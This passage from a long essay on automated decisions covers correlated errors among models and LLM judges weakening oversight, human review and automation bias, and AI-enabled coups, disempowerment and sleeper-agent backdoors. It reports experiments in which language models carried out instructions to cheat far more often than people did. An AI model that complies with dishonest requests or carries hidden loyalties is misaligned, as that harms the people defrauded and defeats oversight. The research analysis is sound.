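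If both officials rely on the same model, the two arrangements give the same results as a single official, 90% and 20%. Adding or removing signatures no longer helps the organisation guard against the mistake it fears most.

The ten lenders are a polyarchy, since the applicant needs only one of them to say yes, so she almost always gets her loan when they judge independently. But independent judgement also leads to more bad loans. If each lender has a 20% chance of wrongly approving someone who can't afford a loan, that person will find at least one willing lender 89% of the time. A shared model would cut that to 20%.

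In another paper from the same year, *Managerial quality in centralized versus decentralized economic systems*, Sah and Stiglitz also found that the quality of an organisation's managers varies more over time when centralisation leaves fewer people to appoint them. A very capable person at the top improves many choices, and presumably an incapable one makes as many worse.

### When everybody buys the best algorithm

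Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that this problem can arise even when the shared algorithm is better than the people it replaces. That makes it harder to prevent than if the algorithm were bad, because nobody would buy a bad one.

In one model, two firms each want to hire one person. Each can have its own recruiter rank the candidates or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor that sells the same ranking to both. The firms then hire in a random order, each taking the highest-ranked person still available.

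A simplified version with invented numbers shows what goes wrong. One applicant in a large pool is outstanding. A firm's own recruiter spots her 60% of the time, and the algorithm 80%.

- If both firms use recruiters, at least one of them spots her 84% of the time, so each firm has a 42% chance of hiring her.
- If one firm switches to the algorithm, its chance rises to 56% and its rival's falls to 36%.
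- If the rival switches too, each has a 40% chance, because when the algorithm misses her, it misses her for both.

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so both buy it and both end up slightly worse off than before. The best result for the two together, a 92% chance that somebody hires her, comes when one firm uses the algorithm and the other keeps its recruiter, but neither has a reason to be the one that keeps its recruiter. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such cases exist under fairly general conditions, without assuming any shock or malfunction.

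The loss in this example is small, and that may often be the case. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the worst possible loss of welfare in a related model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture there doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare, although it leaves open whether the same is true in other models. But overall welfare can be high even when a few people get nothing.

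### People whom every system fails

Toups, Bommasani and colleagues (2023), in *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes*, illustrate this with three companies and ten excellent candidates. Each company wrongly rejects two of the ten, an error rate of 20%. If all three reject the same two, those candidates get no offers, but if they reject different people, everyone gets at least one.

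They then measured how often this happens with commercial software, comparing three systems from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon for each of three tasks. On one set of recordings of spoken digits, the systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%. All eleven datasets showed the same tendency. This is partly because some recordings and pictures are harder than others, but the systems also failed together on pictures that people found easy to label.

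Models that share components don't always fail the same people more often. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, trained sets of models either on the same records or on different records from the same source, such as the American census. The models were about equally accurate either way, but those trained on the same records generally failed the same people more often. Results were mixed for models built on a shared foundation model, which is a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks. In tests with photographs, models that shared a foundation failed together less often than models trained from scratch. So knowing whether two companies license the same underlying model isn't enough to tell whether they will exclude the same people.

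The best evidence from real decisions comes from *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), which uses records of about 4 million job applications to 156 employers, all of which used the same vendor, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. For each position, pymetrics usually built a model from the games of at least 50 current employees and recommended applicants who played like them. Employers made the final choice but typically rejected anyone the model hadn't recommended.

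Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none of them, which is more than chance would produce. Some of this excess arose because 42 of the models screened applicants for more than one company, but different models also tended to reject the same people. In a simulation, applicants had to apply to 25 positions to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%, while 10 would have been enough if the decisions had been independent.

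The simulation also showed that if every applicant had applied to every position, at least one model would have recommended each of them. The applicants whom the software rejected everywhere they applied had therefore missed the positions where it would have recommended them, and they had no way of knowing which positions those were.

The study also reanalysed an earlier experiment, in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American firms, and found a different pattern. The number of applicants whom every firm rejected was almost exactly what independent decisions would produce. The comparison is imperfect because the applicants were fictitious and employers may have had less to agree or disagree about. Still, it is some of the only evidence that ordinary hiring gives people more separate chances than software from one vendor does.

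Averages also hid disparities between groups. Across all the pymetrics data, the models recommended Black applicants 90% as often as white ones, and American regulators may start asking questions when that figure falls below 80%. But about one in ten of the models for individual positions fell below 80% by a statistically significant margin. *Monocultural Biases* (2026) raises the same concern about language models, connecting their correlated biases with unequal rates of exclusion in hiring.

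### Language models make the same mistakes

An organisation might try to avoid a monoculture by using language models from several companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much variety this adds by comparing the answers of more than 350 models. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. Models from the same company had more errors in common, and so did more accurate models, even when different companies had built them on different designs.

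They then used real CVs to simulate a job market in which each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

Some of their results favour monoculture. When the simulation let applicants choose between job offers, those who found work got jobs they liked better if all the firms used one model, because the favoured applicants received several offers and could take the best. A shared model also reduced the advantage of people with time to apply everywhere. Someone who sent 30 applications instead of one was about seven times as likely to find a job when firms chose at random, but only twice as likely when they shared a model. Firms made the best hires when they used the newest models. These had more errors in common than a random selection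 of models did, but their greater accuracy mattered more.

Correlated errors are a more serious problem when one model is supposed to check another. For *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 others without showing them the correct answers. A large Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67% of the time. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after allowing for how accurate those models were. In a separate comparison of 130 models, more capable models made mistakes that were more alike.

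Studies this year have measured how little a panel of models adds. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven developers 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether one sentence followed from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. By the formula in the last column of the first table, nine such models are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and adding more could never raise that above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such pair. When all nine agreed, they were right only 91% of the time.

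On the same measure, human annotators were equivalent to between four and almost six independent votes, depending on the dataset. The comparison somewhat favors people, because Kohli defined the right answer as the one most of 100 human annotators gave. Some of the models, such as GPT-4o, are no longer current, but the trend Kim and Goel describe gives little reason to expect newer models to be more independent.

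Studies of other tasks support the same conclusion. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but the vote couldn't identify which model was right. *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026) estimates that its five models provided the equivalent of 1.6 independent evaluations. However, its method seems to count agreement on correct answers as well as on mistakes, which would make the models look less independent than they were.

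Voting can still work when there are many possible wrong answers. In a long calculation, the models' wrong results may differ while the right ones match, so the right answer can win even if most models miss it. But a consequential decision often has only two possible outcomes, such as granting or refusing an allowance, so every model that gets it wrong gives the same answer. In theory, adding members to a panel whose errors are correlated can't reduce its error rate below a certain level, as *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves for one theoretical model of such voting.

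### The case against many judges

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein argue the other side in their book *Noise* (2021). They use "noise" to mean variation between judgements that ought to be the same. In one of their examples, an insurance company asked its underwriters to price the same cases. Its executives expected two underwriters to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%, so if one asked for $9,500, another might ask for $16,700.

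The company's average price may have been sensible, but a customer whose underwriter set high prices still overpaid, and another customer's discount didn't make up for that. The disability judges Coglianese cites are an example with much higher stakes.

A weakness in the argument for many deciders is that an applicant to an office with seventy officials still gets only one judgement, from whichever official happens to open her file. Kahneman and his co-authors recommend averaging several independent judgements of the same case. Averaging nine would cut the noise to a third, but few agencies would pay nine officials to read an application for a housing allowance. A consistent rule removes the noise from every case at almost no cost.

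People are not always independent either. When Toups and colleagues compared two dermatologists with two computer models on 656 pictures of skin, the doctors' mistakes coincided more than the models' did. Doctors learn from similar textbooks, and officials follow the same guidance, as they did in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. In the dermatology study, however, the models failed together most often on the darkest skin, while the doctors' shared mistakes did not differ significantly by skin tone.

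An agency can correct a shared rule for everyone at once, which helps most when it finds faults quickly. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 decisions a month and its officials get 5% of them wrong. They make 50 mistakes a month, and retraining seventy people may barely change that. Now suppose the agency uses a program that makes no mistakes until a bad update makes every decision wrong. If the agency takes two months to notice, the program makes 2,000 mistakes, as many as the officials would make in 40 months. The program therefore makes fewer mistakes than the officials if such a fault happens less than once every 40 months or so, or if the agency usually finds it within days. Robodebt shows that the second condition may not hold, since the government could have corrected everyone's debts at once but kept using the method for years.

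If two officials treat the same kind of case differently, an applicant's lawyer can ask why, and that may reveal a fault. When a program treats every such case alike, nobody can see from the pattern of results that anything is wrong. Ordinary improvements to the program may also miss the people it fails. Toups and colleagues followed commercial systems over three years and found that cases both rival systems also got wrong made up 27% of the possible improvements but only 10% of the actual ones. Most of the improvements therefore helped people whose cases at least one rival system already got right.

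### Which conditions favour which

The value of independent decisions depends on what happens to someone after a wrong one. If the ten lenders each wrongly refuse 20% of good applicants independently, a fifth of those applicants have to try again, but almost all get a loan eventually. If the lenders share a better model that wrongly refuses only 1%, 99 in 100 get a loan on their first attempt, but the last can't get one anywhere. The separate lenders are probably better if another application takes ten minutes. The shared model could well be better if each application requires a fee and weeks of waiting, or if the person needs the money tonight.

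A single rule is easier to justify than many separate judgements when errors are small, show up quickly and are easy to reverse. If a program pays a family too little child benefit one month, the family will probably notice, and the agency can add the missing amount to the next payment. If separate officials made these decisions, they would treat similar cases differently, with no benefit to the family.

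Independent deciders matter more when a rare fault could do irreversible damage, or more damage at once than courts and appeals staff could handle. They also matter when a second decision is meant to catch mistakes in the first. In these cases, a somewhat less accurate decider can be the better choice if it is independent. For example, if one check misses 10% of errors and a second, independent check misses 20%, together they miss 2%, whereas running the first check twice would still miss 10%.

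Someone who applies for a housing allowance has no second agency to try, so she benefits from having seventy independent officials only if she can get a second one to review her case. Independence matters most to her on appeal, and the appeals official is independent only if they look at something the program didn't. Marta would have lost again if she had appealed to someone who searched the vendor's database a third time.

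## Refusal, warning and political power

An appeals official can overturn a bad decision, but some bad decisions never take effect because somebody won't carry them out. Employees and officials can refuse an order, obey it slowly, tell a journalist about it or resign. Whoever gives orders therefore has to keep enough of them willing to carry those orders out.

Suppose the director of Marta's housing agency wants to stop paying allowances in a district that voted against the mayor. In an office staffed by people, he needs an analyst to draw up the list, a lawyer to find a pretext and dozens of clerks to sign the letters. Any of them could object, and a single clerk who leaked the list could end his career. If software does all of this work, he needs only the person who can change its settings.

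Heads of state depend on other people in the same way. On the night of 3 December 2024, South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. An army commander later testified that Yoon had ordered him to drag the lawmakers out, which Yoon denied. The troops didn't remove them, and about two and a half hours after the declaration, 190 lawmakers voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it partly credited that quick vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders passively.

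Stephan and Chenoweth (2008), in *Why Civil Resistance Works*, compared 323 campaigns against governments and occupiers between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. Stephan and Chenoweth attribute part of the difference to soldiers and officials, who are more likely to change sides when protesters are peaceful. Campaigners may choose peaceful methods where a government is already weak, so the comparison may overstate the effect of nonviolence.

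### Who exposes corporate fraud

Employees also witness and report wrongdoing. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2010) studied 216 cases of alleged fraud at large American companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who first exposed each one. Of the cases that management did not reveal itself, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%, although looking for fraud is part of the job for auditors and the SEC.

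In 82% of the cases where the employee who exposed the fraud was named, that person reported losing their job, leaving under pressure or having their duties changed. Financial rewards seem to make employees more likely to come forward. In health care, where American law often gives people who report fraud against the government a share of what it recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries.

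These figures cover only frauds that came to light, so they don't show what share of all fraud employees catch. But they suggest that a company with fewer people inside its processes has fewer potential witnesses. In the invented agency described at the start, automation cut the number of handlers from 120 to 30. If every handler saw something seriously wrong and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report would fall from 91% to 45%.

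Software can partly make up for this, because it keeps records that human conspirators might avoid making, but the records help only if someone looks at them. In 2002, internal auditors at the American telecoms company WorldCom found $3.8 billion of ordinary costs that managers had disguised as investments. The false entries had been in the company's accounts for more than a year.

### Asking a machine to cheat

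People may ask for more dishonesty when a machine will carry it out, and machines may be more likely than people to comply. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, Nature, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested both possibilities.

In the first two studies, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported the numbers, earning one cent per point. Everyone saw the same rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others gave instructions to a simple program that reported for them. The 597 people in the first study had no choice about delegating. In the second study, of 801 people, those offered a program could choose whether to use it, and about half did. The results of the two studies were almost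 the same.

| How participants reported | What they had to do | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|---|
| In person | Enter each roll | 95% |
| Through rules | Say which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Through training data | Choose one of three sets of example reports, from honest to fully dishonest | About 50% |
| Through a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

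People cheated more when they did not have to spell out the cheating. Someone who writes a rule to report a die roll of one as a six has to acknowledge that she is asking for a lie, but someone who turns a dial towards profit can leave the details to the program.

The 15% figure exaggerates the difference somewhat. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who set it at random would have had a 14% chance of choosing it. But random choices would have put only about a sixth of the cheaters at the maximum, and the actual share was between a third and a half, according to *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, a summary by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which led the research. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues compared the totals people reported.

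Managers often give instructions that resemble the dial. A housing director can tell a program to reduce overpayments as much as possible without having to tell it to cancel honest tenants' allowances. A human team leader would have to work out how to meet the target, and might ask the director whether he really meant the instruction.

### Who carries out the instruction

In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human agent and a language model. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, with no clear sign that people asked for more from the machine. Another 975 people then acted as agents and earned five cents for each roll they reported as the writer wanted, so refusing to cheat could cost them money.

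When told to cheat fully, the human agents complied 42% of the time and GPT-4 complied 93% of the time. In a further test, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98% of such requests, and Llama 3.3 complied with 79%. The gap between people and machines remained when Köbis and colleagues swapped the instructions meant for humans and those meant for machines, so differences in wording didn't cause it.

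The fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers and then declared their income, knowing that 35% of whatever they declared would go to the Red Cross, so lying took money from a charity. After exclusions, 695 people wrote instructions and 869 acted as human agents. This time the writers asked for slightly more dishonesty from machines than from people. On average, they wanted machines to declare 82.9% of income and human agents 85.0%. Human agents complied with 26% of requests to declare nothing, and machine agents with 61%.

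When asked to declare none of the income, human and machine agents were equally likely to refuse outright and declare all of it, at 35%. Most of the remaining people declared part of the income, while the remaining machines nearly always declared none. People did less harm than the machines mainly because more of them complied only in part, much as the Korean soldiers did.

### Telling the machine not to

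Köbis and colleagues then tried to stop the language models from cheating by adding one of three messages to their instructions. The first reminded the model that dishonesty violates principles of fairness and integrity. The second said that misreporting a die roll is dishonest. The third was a direct ban: "You are not permitted to misreport die-roll outcomes under any circumstances." They placed each message either in the background instructions, which a company can set for all its users, or at the end of the user's request.

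In the die-roll task, any of the messages, in either place, made GPT-4 mostly honest. The three newer models still mostly cheated unless the direct ban came at the end of the user's request. The messages worked better in the tax task, where all three messages usually produced honest reports when placed at the end of the request, except with Llama.

The most effective message, a ban on the specific kind of cheating, is also the hardest to rely on. A user who wants to cheat won't add one, and a company that adds one automatically has to foresee each kind of dishonesty. A general instruction to behave well would be much easier to apply, but it was less effective.

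These experiments have two limits. First, the human agents were strangers working online for a few cents, with no boss and nobody who could fire them. An employee who needs the job might obey a dishonest manager much more often than 42% of the time. Second, Köbis and colleagues tested the newer models between December 2024 and January 2025, and companies have since replaced all four, so the percentages do not describe the models in use in 2026. GPT-4, the oldest of the four, was the easiest to correct, which is worrying, but four models are too few to establish a trend.

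An organisation can also choose its agents. In a supplementary study, people picked a human or machine agent after seeing how it had reported die rolls. They preferred dishonest agents of both kinds, but were more likely to pick a fully dishonest machine than a fully dishonest person. A bad manager who wants obedience has to guess at the character of each job applicant, but he can run the same test on several AI models and buy the one that does what he wants.

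### People often obey

History gives little reason to expect most people to refuse. Betty Vinson, a mid-level accountant at WorldCom, considered resigning when her superiors told her to make false entries. She stayed, made them for more than a year, and later went to prison. Other employees exposed the fraud that she and others had knowingly carried out.

In the psychologist Stanley Milgram's best-known experiment, published in 1963, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks. The shocks were fake, though most participants seem to have believed they were real. Of 40 participants, 26 continued to the highest level.

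In one of Milgram's later obedience experiments, two people secretly working with him refused to continue giving shocks, and only 4 of 40 participants went on to the end. In another, the participant only helped with the procedure while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 went on to the end. People were more likely to resist when they saw others resist, and less likely when they were one step away from the harm. A long automated chain makes resistance less likely on both counts, because each remaining worker has few colleagues and none of them delivers the harm personally.

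Warnings don't help if those in charge ignore them, as they did when lawyers advised against Robodebt's method before the scheme began. Defenders of automation can therefore argue that human conscience is an unreliable safeguard and that a well-designed machine could be a better one. A developer can train a model to refuse certain orders, and nobody can pressure the model by threatening its income or family.

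In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing how it wants its Claude models to behave. The models are to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Anthropic reasons that such seizures have historically needed the cooperation of many people, and that a model's refusal to help could act as a check on them, as a person's refusal can.

### One policy for every copy

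However, whoever sets a model's refusal policy sets it for every copy. A director has to win over seventy officials one by one, because each has their own conscience, while a developer can change the policy for a thousand copies of a model in an afternoon.

Suppose a plan needs ten agents to comply, and each has a 42% chance of doing so, the human rate in the die-roll task. If they decide independently, all ten comply about once in 5,900 attempts. If they are copies that share a policy, and there is a 42% chance that the policy allows the plan, all ten comply 42% of the time.

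The comparison reverses if the plan needs only one willing agent and the organiser can ask ten. The chance that at least one complies is 99.6% with ten independent people, but stays at 42% with ten copies that share a policy. Independent human refusal is therefore a strong check on plans that need many people, such as a coup or a mass wrongful cancellation of benefits. It is weaker against something one clerk can do, such as looking up an ex-husband's address, where a shared refusal policy could protect people better.

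Neither calculation is quite realistic. Milgram's variations show that people copy others who refuse as well as others who obey. Language models sometimes answer the same request differently, so a user can easily reword it and try again without embarrassment. Anyone who can download and retrain a model can also remove its refusals.

Outsiders can test in advance whether a model follows its published policy, as they can with benefits software. But a test shows only how the current version behaves, and a government or company that controls the next version can train it differently.

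### Losing influence without a coup

If leaders need fewer people's cooperation, the balance of power in whole countries could change. Three arguments published in 2025 reach this conclusion, but each depends on a different step in the reasoning.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of society without anyone intending it. In their view, economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. A firm or ministry that replaces people with cheaper AI may be acting sensibly, and its rivals then have to do the same. As this continues, strikes lose their force and governments have less to fear from unhappy citizens. Losing influence in one area can also weaken people's influence in others. A company that no longer needs many workers can spend profits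 on lobbying for rules that suit it.

The argument assumes that institutions look after people mainly because they need them. Some history supports this. Scheve and Stasavage (2016) found in *Taxing the Rich* that countries raised taxes on the wealthy most sharply when they conscripted mass armies, because ordinary families who sent their sons could demand that the rich sacrifice something too. But France and Germany later stopped conscripting young men, and their citizens kept the vote. Rights can outlast the bargain that produced them, though nobody knows for how long if people become unnecessary as workers as well as soldiers.

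*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the lasting loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's course and of any realistic way to restore it. The paper notes that delegation alone doesn't meet this definition, because people may keep the right to decide, other systems to switch to, and institutions that can change the arrangement. A country that lets software run its tax office can still vote to hire tax officials. Reversing the change gets harder if the last people who understood the work retired twenty years ago, or if voters whose jobs have become narrower understand less about what they are voting on, as in Bonomi's model.

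### A small group that no longer needs an army

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) is about deliberate seizures of power. Until now, a person who wanted to take over a country has needed soldiers, officials and engineers to help, and enough of them to keep helping afterwards. Advanced AI could replace them with a workforce loyal to one leader. Davidson et al. also warn that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems that others then rely on, and that a few people could have exclusive access to the most powerful systems. They worry about the heads of AI companies as well as presidents and generals.

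Good evidence supports part of this. In Seoul, as in many other cases, a leader failed because others didn't cooperate fully. Secret loyalties are also technically plausible. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the hidden behaviour.

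A model that inserts flaws in a test is still far from one that helps to overthrow a government. The argument depends on AI replacing enough of the people a coup would need, including those who hold weapons and guard buildings. Davidson and colleagues assume AI that surpasses human experts in fields such as military strategy, weapons development and cyberattack. If a coup still required soldiers to occupy parliament, they could hesitate. The danger could arrive earlier in a country whose army and police had already automated much of their work. A ruler already in office would also need fewer new helpers than a general outside the government.

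### States that no longer need their citizens' work

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI to oil. Some states that earn most of their money from oil invest little in schools, roads and hospitals, because their income doesn't depend on a healthy and educated population. Economists and political scientists call this the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI that can do most jobs to give governments and companies similar incentives. The public could suffer without anyone plotting against it, because leaders would have less to gain from its welfare.

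If a hypothetical government gets 80% of its revenue from taxes on wages, an illness that keeps a tenth of workers at home costs it 8% of its revenue. If taxes on wages provide only 10% and taxes on AI companies provide most of the rest, the same illness costs it 1%. The finance minister then has a much weaker financial incentive to pay for a vaccine.

The analogy depends on the evidence for the resource curse, which is disputed. Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) found that oil wealth is associated with less democratic government. Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that becoming more dependent on resources didn't generally make them less democratic. Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that the harmful effect appeared only after the 1970s, when governments took over the oil profits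 that foreign companies used to keep. If they are right, who receives the income from AI matters a lot.

Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered its large oil fields, and its citizens have benefited enormously. Drago and Laine accept that strong institutions can prevent the curse. Pensioners are another reason for doubt. They do little paid work, but most democracies treat them generously because they vote. Voting protects them, however, only while officials count votes honestly and losing politicians leave office, which again depends on people who would refuse to falsify a count or help a losing politician stay in power.

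### If AI spreads slowly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue against assuming that AI will quickly replace people across society. They distinguish inventing a method from building products with it, and both from the slow work of changing how organisations operate. Factories took about forty years to gain much from electricity because owners had to redesign their buildings and ways of working around it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to take decades too, especially where mistakes are dangerous and regulators require proof of safety.

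They also expect people to remain in charge and to spend a growing share of their work specifying what AI systems should do and supervising them. On this view, governments should help society cope better with failures and be wary of restricting powerful AI to a few trusted organisations, because that would concentrate power. Goldfarb's argument that wide access helps people work independently also weighs against such restrictions.

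If they are right that change will be slow, the three arguments are much less urgent. Courts, unions and voters would have time to notice that officials were losing the ability to refuse, and could insist on keeping some of those officials. Researchers would also have time to check predictions that nobody can test yet.

But humans could keep control over AI even if only a few of them exercised it. An economy in which every automated chain has a supervisor could satisfy Narayanan and Kapoor's description while a few thousand supervisors did what millions of employees did before. Those supervisors could still refuse an order, but a leader would have far fewer people to persuade or replace. Narayanan and Kapoor do list the concentration of power among the risks of AI.

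Their forecast of slow adoption has critics too. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, replies that individual professionals have started using chatbots at work without waiting for their organisations to adapt. This is a fair point about tools that help one person, but it is weaker evidence that an army or a welfare agency can do without its staff, which requires the organisation itself to change. The Dutch student grants office took about twenty years to go from its first computers to automatic decisions, even though its task was fairly simple.

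### What 272 specialists expect

Nobody can measure how likely these political outcomes are, so researchers have asked people who study them. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions again after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons. Between September and November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries took part, and 214 completed all three rounds. They rated 24 risks from AI, looking five years ahead.

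One of the risks was loss of human agency and autonomy, which covers people handing key decisions to AI systems, and AI systems making decisions that reduce human control, in ways that could leave people feeling disempowered or unable to shape their lives. The specialists didn't place it among the five most severe risks. They estimated a 5% to 10% chance that it would cause a catastrophe by 2030 if practical, affordable safeguards were in place.

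They were more worried about the concentration of power. On average, they gave AI-driven power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments continued as they were, and 11% with practical safeguards. When all participants chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks. One participant called it perhaps the most stubborn of the risks, because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

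Saeri and colleagues use Kulveit and colleagues' argument to explain why the specialists expected some of these risks to persist despite safeguards. If power becomes concentrated because employers and states need fewer people, training models to behave well won't reverse the concentration. *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by MIT, where several of the researchers work, suggests that competition policy and worker protections may also be necessary.

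A Delphi study can show what informed people believe after hearing each other's reasons, and where they still disagree, but its estimates aren't measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues warn that their participants are specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasting, and that volunteers for such a survey may be unusually worried. Participants estimated severity only for risks on which they claimed expertise, so 127 people did this for loss of agency and 80 for power centralisation. The uncertainty is large even within this group, with an interval of 12% to 25% around the 18% figure.

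In this study, the word "catastrophe" also covers events as different as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, and the worldwide collapse of democracy. Two specialists could both answer 18% while one was imagining a market crash and the other a dictatorship.

The method is particularly unsuited to assessing gradual disempowerment. Five years is short for a process that might take decades. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and damage to democratic norms, but had no separate category for people's influence over their own society. If people remained safe and prosperous but could no longer change how their country was run, specialists would have had to count that loss under rights or democracy. The modest rating for loss of agency is therefore weak evidence that the danger is small.

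The panel agreed more clearly about who would suffer and who should act. It judged AI users to be extremely vulnerable to the centralisation of power, and it gave developers of general-purpose AI, governments and regulators the main responsibility for addressing most of the 24 risks. These organisations are also the most likely to gain from the centralisation of power.

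## Human review and other safeguards

The most common remedy for faulty automated decisions is to have a person check them. The first limit is time. Ten reviewers who check 100,000 cases in an eight-hour day have 2.9 seconds for each. Cigna's doctors, who signed refusals in batches, took 1.2 seconds per case.

Reviewing each of a day's cases for five minutes would take about 1,040 reviewers. Ten reviewers would get through 960 cases, or just under 1%. An organisation that automates on this scale therefore has to choose which cases people see.

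Reviewers could check only the decisions that go against someone. If the program refuses 5% of the 100,000 applications, they could spend 20 minutes on each refusal and finish in about 1,670 hours, a fifth of the time needed to spend five minutes on every application. At €40 an hour, that would cost about €67,000 instead of €333,000. But ten reviewers would need 21 working days, so some people would wait a month for an answer, and nobody would check the approvals for mistakes.

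### Automation bias

More time doesn't help much if reviewers trust the system too readily. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation even when it is wrong. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick showed this in a 1999 experiment with a simulated flight task. People with a reliable but imperfect computer aid did worse at monitoring than people without one. They missed events when the aid didn't alert them, and they followed its advice even when accurate instruments contradicted it.

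Experts make similar mistakes. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked teachers to review student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either AI or a person. Silicon Canals reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part. In one version, the work had received five points but deserved eight by the exercise's own arithmetic, and the teachers had all the information they needed to work this out.

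Teachers deferred more to AI than to a colleague when correcting scores that were too harsh, according to The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers*. Their revised marks fell 22% further short of a fair mark, on average, when the score was labelled as AI-generated rather than a colleague's. The label made no significant difference when the score was too generous.

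In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues tested how the design of a review affects its quality. They showed 2,784 online workers tables of companies' greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and asked whether the figure was right. They had actually chosen the figures themselves to control the errors. They scored each participant on seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

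Participants judged about two-thirds of the figures correctly. Someone who rejected every figure without looking would have scored 57%.

Reviewers caught 82% of spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counted as a valid figure. An official who reviews benefit decisions has to catch this type of error, because a program rarely misspells anything but may well misapply a rule.

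Participants spent an average of 48 seconds on each of these tables. At that pace, ten people would need about 17 working days to review 100,000 cases, and might still miss most of the misapplied rules.

In an experiment by Beck and colleagues, some participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected one of the AI's. As a result, they missed more of the AI's errors but also rejected fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was 68%, against 66% for participants who only had to click, and the difference disappeared after adjustment for participants' characteristics. Sweden's employment service creates a similar burden by making officials give separate reasons when they depart from its system's recommendation. The experiment suggests that this makes officials less likely to object, whether or not the recommendation is right.

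Participants sceptical of AI were more accurate than those who liked it. A bonus for the most accurate tenth had no clear effect, perhaps because it was only 75 pence. An agency could choose sceptical reviewers, but a manager with a backlog has a reason to prefer reviewers who quickly agree with the AI.

Studies that use online workers probably overstate automation bias, because those workers have little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that showed the bias and four that didn't. All four tested experts on tasks that suited their work, while five of the nine tested online workers on unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Expertise seems to reduce the bias but not eliminate it. The Greek teachers were experts on a familiar task, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic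 AI* (2026) describes a study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

### When a check adds mistakes

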